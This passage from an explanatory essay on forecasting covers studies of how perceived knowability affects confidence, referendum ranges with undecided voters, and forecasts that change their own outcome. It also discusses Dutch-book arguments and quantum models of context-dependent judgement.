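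People may simply have had better evidence about oceans than about football. To allow for this, Tannenbaum and colleagues also asked how strong each side was, for example how good each team was or how large each ocean. They then fitted the formula

odds = (strength of one side / strength of the other)ᵏ

If one side seems twice as strong, a k of 1 gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, and a k of 2 gives 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Across the twelve questions, k was higher for subjects that seemed more knowable (a correlation of 0.88). People therefore gave more extreme probabilities for the same difference in strength when the answer seemed knowable.

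The third study comes closest to separating whether an answer can be known from whether it already exists. Its 199 participants judged which of two American cities had been warmer the year before, either on average over the whole year or on an arbitrarily chosen day. The average k was 2.17 for the whole year and 1.53 for the single day. Last year's temperatures were fixed in both cases, but choosing a day arbitrarily introduced chance, and people became more cautious. The scale therefore measures how random an answer seems rather than whether it already exists. None of the four studies included a question where asking it might help produce the answer, so they cannot show whether people recognise that kind of uncertainty.

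In the last study, 100 students predicted a series of Xs and Os, then estimated which cities would be warmer on a future date. Students told to look for a pattern in the letters gave more extreme weather estimates than those who believed the letters were random. But the two groups rated the weather questions as almost equally knowable (4.39 and 4.27), so it is unclear whether the instructions worked as the researchers intended.

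More extreme estimates were neither more nor less accurate overall. Tannenbaum and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Good calibration and good resolution both improve the score. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for instance, events given a 40 per cent chance happen 40 per cent of the time. They have good resolution if they separate events that happen from events that don't. People who saw events as more knowable had worse calibration, because they were overconfident, but better resolution, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

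Which effect is larger depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose one forecaster gives every favourite a 70 per cent chance and another gives every favourite 90. If favourites win 70 per cent of the time, the cautious forecaster scores 0.21 and the bold one 0.25, no better than always saying 50 per cent. If favourites win 95 per cent of the time, the bold forecaster does better, scoring 0.05 against 0.11. Tannenbaum and colleagues found the same pattern in the three studies where they could measure accuracy: seeing events as knowable improved accuracy on easy questions and reduced it on hard ones. They suggest that forecasters who tend to be overconfident should think more about the role of chance.

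### A referendum with undecided voters

Take the shares from Aerts's imaginary poll: 15 per cent of voters are settled on yes, 15 per cent are settled on no, and 70 per cent are unsettled. Suppose for simplicity that everyone votes. If a share q of the unsettled voters choose yes, the result is

yes vote (per cent) = 15 + 70q

Since q can range from 0 to 1, the yes vote can be anywhere between 15 and 85 per cent. These are Aerts's bounds between certain and possible outcomes.

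In this range, 15 and 85 per cent are different results that the referendum could have, whereas the estimates for Abbottabad were rival probabilities for a single fact. Taking the midpoint, as one can with rival probabilities, would therefore be a mistake. Friedman and Zeckhauser likewise advise analysts to combine probabilities but not to reduce a range of possible outcomes to one figure. To narrow the range, a forecaster needs evidence about how unsettled voters respond to the conditions of this vote.

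Suppose a pollster tries several wordings on random groups a month before the vote and can identify the unsettled voters fairly well. Depending on the wording, between 40 and 70 per cent of them say yes. With the wording that will appear on the ballot, the figure is 60 per cent, which would give an overall yes vote of 57 per cent. But in past referendums with similar campaigns, support for yes among unsettled voters fell by 2 to 12 points in the last month. A similar fall would leave support among these voters between 48 and 58 per cent.

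| Evidence used | Unsettled voters choosing yes (per cent) | Yes vote (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the shares of settled voters | 0 to 100 | 15 to 85 |
| Polls with several wordings | 40 to 70 | 43 to 64 |
| The ballot's wording and swings in past campaigns | 48 to 58 | 48.6 to 55.6 |

If every value in the last row is equally likely, yes has an 80 per cent chance of winning, because it wins whenever more than half of the unsettled voters choose it. The first row follows from arithmetic, but the others depend on how closely the vote will resemble the polls and the earlier referendums. A new scandal could push the result outside the range in the last row, but not the range in the first.

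A larger sample would help much less. With the ballot's wording, a random sample of 1,000 people puts the yes vote at 57 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 points. A sample of 100,000 reduces the margin to 0.3 points. The pollster then knows precisely how people answered that wording a month before the vote, but the result could still be 49 per cent. If the pollster had used only a different wording, the larger sample would have measured answers to the wrong question more precisely. Dividing the 100,000 people into 100 groups, with different wordings, preceding questions and interview dates, would reveal more about what influences unsettled voters. It still would not show how they will react to arguments nobody has made yet.

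Real polls also miss by more than their published margins. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) cite research showing that their total error is often about twice the sampling error. Past swings are a limited guide too, because there are few comparable votes. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) discusses a paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that American presidential elections are too rare to show whether forecasters have any skill. The same must be true of most referendums.

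Forecasters may also forget to allow for their own ignorance. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people gave estimates roughly as spread out as the real outcomes, but did not widen them enough to account for what they did not know. A referendum forecaster who has seen only three past campaigns should therefore use a wider range than those three swings suggest.

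### Forecasts that change the result

A published forecast becomes part of the context in which people vote. Some voters may join the side that seems to be winning, while others may support the underdog or stay at home. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon, and separately the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still be accurate, even though any correction for the voters' reaction would produce a new reaction.

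Let F be the published forecast of the yes vote, as a percentage, and V the percentage that then votes yes. Suppose a small change in F never makes V jump. V can't be below F when F is 0, or above F when F is 100, so V must equal F for at least one value of F from 0 to 100. Such a value is called a fixed point, and publishing it as the forecast makes the forecast come true.

For example, suppose that some unsettled voters sympathise with the underdog, so that

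V = 57 − 0.4 × (F − 50)

If the forecaster publishes 57 per cent, the yes vote falls to 54.2. If she publishes 55, it is exactly 55. She can find this accurate forecast without endlessly revising it as voters react, but she needs to know the formula for how the vote responds to her forecast, which the proof does not give.

There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose that unsettled voters follow the leader, so that each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 adds 1.5 points to the yes vote, up to a limit of 85, and each point below 50 subtracts 1.5, down to a limit of 15. A published forecast of 15, 50 or 85 per cent would then come true. If a forecaster published 85 and turned out to be right, her forecast would have helped to produce the result, so its accuracy would not show that she had discovered anything about the voters beforehand.

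If the reaction does jump, there may be no fixed point. Suppose yes gets 45 per cent whenever the published forecast is above 50, and 55 per cent otherwise. Every published forecast of the vote is then wrong, but a forecaster who knows what someone else has published can still predict the result correctly in private.

Westwood and colleagues tested whether published odds affect people's willingness to vote. They first showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race, either as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning. In the study, an expected vote of 55 per cent corresponded to an 87 per cent chance of winning. People who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote on average, but those who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent. About 9 per cent of those who saw only a chance of winning gave nearly the same figure as their estimate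 of the vote, apparently confusing the two.

In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15 and belonged to one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast of their team's vote share and its chance of winning. The researchers had chosen these forecasts at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the forecast chance of winning was 20 points further from 50%, and by 6.9 percentage points when it was 40 points further.

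Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the forecast vote share, but it may have had one. The estimated effect of each percentage point was not much smaller than for the chance of winning, but it was far less certain, partly because the vote shares varied only between 40 and 60 per cent. They also found no difference between favourites and underdogs in the game. Odds can change who wins a real election only if they discourage one side more than the other, because the winner stays the same if both sides lose the same proportion of their voters. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts discouraged Democrats more in 2016, when they heavily favoured Hillary Clinton and reached mainly left-leaning audiences.

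A forecast can also move other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives, because its model had misread partial counts. Odds on a betting market rose above 50 per cent at about the same time. Anyone who treated the market as independent confirmation of the forecast would have counted the same mistake twice.

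### Bets on recorded and unrecorded answers

A forecaster may wonder whether to keep using the classical rules when the context can change an answer. De Finetti defended these rules with the Dutch-book argument, which treats a probability as a price. Someone whose probability for an event is 0.6 should regard 60 cents as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket on yes winning the referendum and 50 cents for a ticket on yes not winning. The tickets cost $1.10 and exactly one will pay $1, so the buyer loses 10 cents either way. If the prices added up to less than $1, an opponent could buy both tickets and make a certain profit. Similar arguments establish the other basic rules, and prices that obey them all are safe from a Dutch book.

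The argument also applies to answers that did not exist before the question. Suppose a respondent in Gallup's poll on Clinton and Gore will hear the Gore question first. A forecaster buys a $1 ticket on yes to both men for 56.3 cents and another on yes to Clinton but no to Gore for 2.5 cents. She also sells a $1 ticket on yes to Clinton for 53.5 cents, the rate among people who heard the Clinton question first. If the respondent says yes to Clinton, the forecaster collects $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise, she collects and pays out nothing. Either way, she loses 5.3 cents, because she paid that much more for the two tickets than she received for the third. The bets depend only on the recorded answers, so she loses the same amount whether or not the respondent had an opinion before the interview.

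Her mistake was to use a price from one question order in the other. If the third ticket had concerned a different respondent, who heard the Clinton question first, the payments might not have cancelled out. The Dutch-book argument therefore requires classical probabilities within each question order, but it does not require "yes to Clinton" to have the same probability in both.

Bets on questions that nobody asks are harder to settle. Suppose someone buys three tickets, one for each pair among three yes-no questions. Each ticket costs 80 cents and pays $1 if the respondent's answers to that pair differ. If the respondent answers all three questions, at most two pairs can differ, so the buyer pays $2.40 and gets back at most $2. If the respondent answers only two, nobody can settle the bets on the other two pairs, so it is fair to refund them, and the remaining ticket may make a profit of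 20 cents. A person who believes that everyone has a hidden answer to every question may still object to the prices, but no sequence of actual payments can prove that objection right.

### Can quantum reasoning be rational?

*The rational status of quantum cognition* (Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar argument to defend some judgements that look irrational. Its main example is a problem by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which participants read about a woman called Linda, whose description suggests a feminist and not a bank teller. Many judge her more likely to be a feminist and a bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is known as the conjunction fallacy. If "bank teller" means the same thing in both statements, every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so someone who buys a ticket on the combination for 30 cents and sells one on "bank teller" for 20 cents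 is certain to lose at least 10 cents.

Pothos and colleagues reply that the bank teller question may change meaning when it is asked together with a question about feminism. People may ask themselves what kind of bank teller a feminist would be, and find the idea more plausible than they did at first. Being a bank teller is then a different event, with a different probability, when it is asked about alone than when it is asked about together with being a feminist, so the bets no longer guarantee a loss. Pothos and colleagues prove that quantum probabilities satisfy the conditions of the Dutch-book theorem when each context has its own classical probability space.

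Pothos and colleagues also looked for evidence that the question's meaning changes. More than 1,800 people took part online, divided between three stories. For Linda's story, participants estimated how many of 100 women like her were bank tellers. Some answered this question separately, and others answered it alongside questions about how many were feminists and how many were both. The typical estimate was about 9 in the first group and about 11 in the second. The other stories also showed small differences. These results fit a change of meaning, but we would also expect them if people's estimates drifted towards other numbers they had just considered. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

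They accept a more important limit on their defence. A person's hair and eye colour do not depend on which question comes first, so it is a mistake to think that someone is more likely to have both blond hair and blue eyes than to have blue eyes. The same applies to a bet on Linda's job if her employer's records will settle it. Prices that depend on context are safe only if the bets themselves distinguish the contexts. Pothos and colleagues suggest that this can happen when the person judging the bets agrees with the bettor that the meaning has changed.

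The theorem does not favour quantum over classical reasoning either, since its proof gives each context a classical model. Quantum theory adds rules connecting the contexts, such as the QQ equality. How well a forecaster does by relying on those rules depends on whether people's answers follow them, and she cannot justify the rules with a Dutch book argument. *Uncertainty about the value of quantum probability for cognitive modeling* (2013), a commentary on earlier work by Pothos and Busemeyer, similarly argued that their examples showed quantum probability to be a logical possibility but gave no convincing evidence that it offers special insight into rationality.

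### Putting the context into the forecast

A referendum forecast should therefore say which wording, date and campaign it assumes, and whether it allows for its own publication. If an independent commission has yet to choose the wording, the forecaster can use the law of total probability. Suppose that yes has an 80 per cent chance of winning under one wording and a 30 per cent chance under another, and that the commission has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first:

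0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

The people who will choose the wording, however, need the two conditional figures, because an average would hide the effect of their decision.

A forecaster also has to consider whether gathering more information could change what is being forecast. Studying photographs of the Abbottabad compound could not affect who lived there, but sending a stranger to the gate might have driven bin Laden away. A private poll of 1,000 voters will hardly affect a national referendum, though publishing the results can influence millions. Even a private poll may affect the people interviewed, so a pollster who wants to know how everyone else will vote should not rely on interviewing the same group every week.

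The forecaster's beliefs may be unsettled too, even when the fact they concern is settled. An analyst may know the evidence about Abbottabad well and still have no probability in mind until the president asks for one. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a standard way to find it. The analyst chooses between a prize if bin Laden is there and the same prize if a marble drawn from an urn is red, and the number of red marbles changes until she has no preference. This procedure may help to form the belief it is meant to measure, and so may hearing a confident colleague say 95 per cent.

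She can guard against this by writing down an estimate before the meeting, and by going through the choices twice, starting once with very few red marbles and once with very many. If she arrives at 55 per cent one way and 70 the other, her estimate depends partly on where she started and not only on her evidence about where bin Laden is. A president who has to act on the number should know that.
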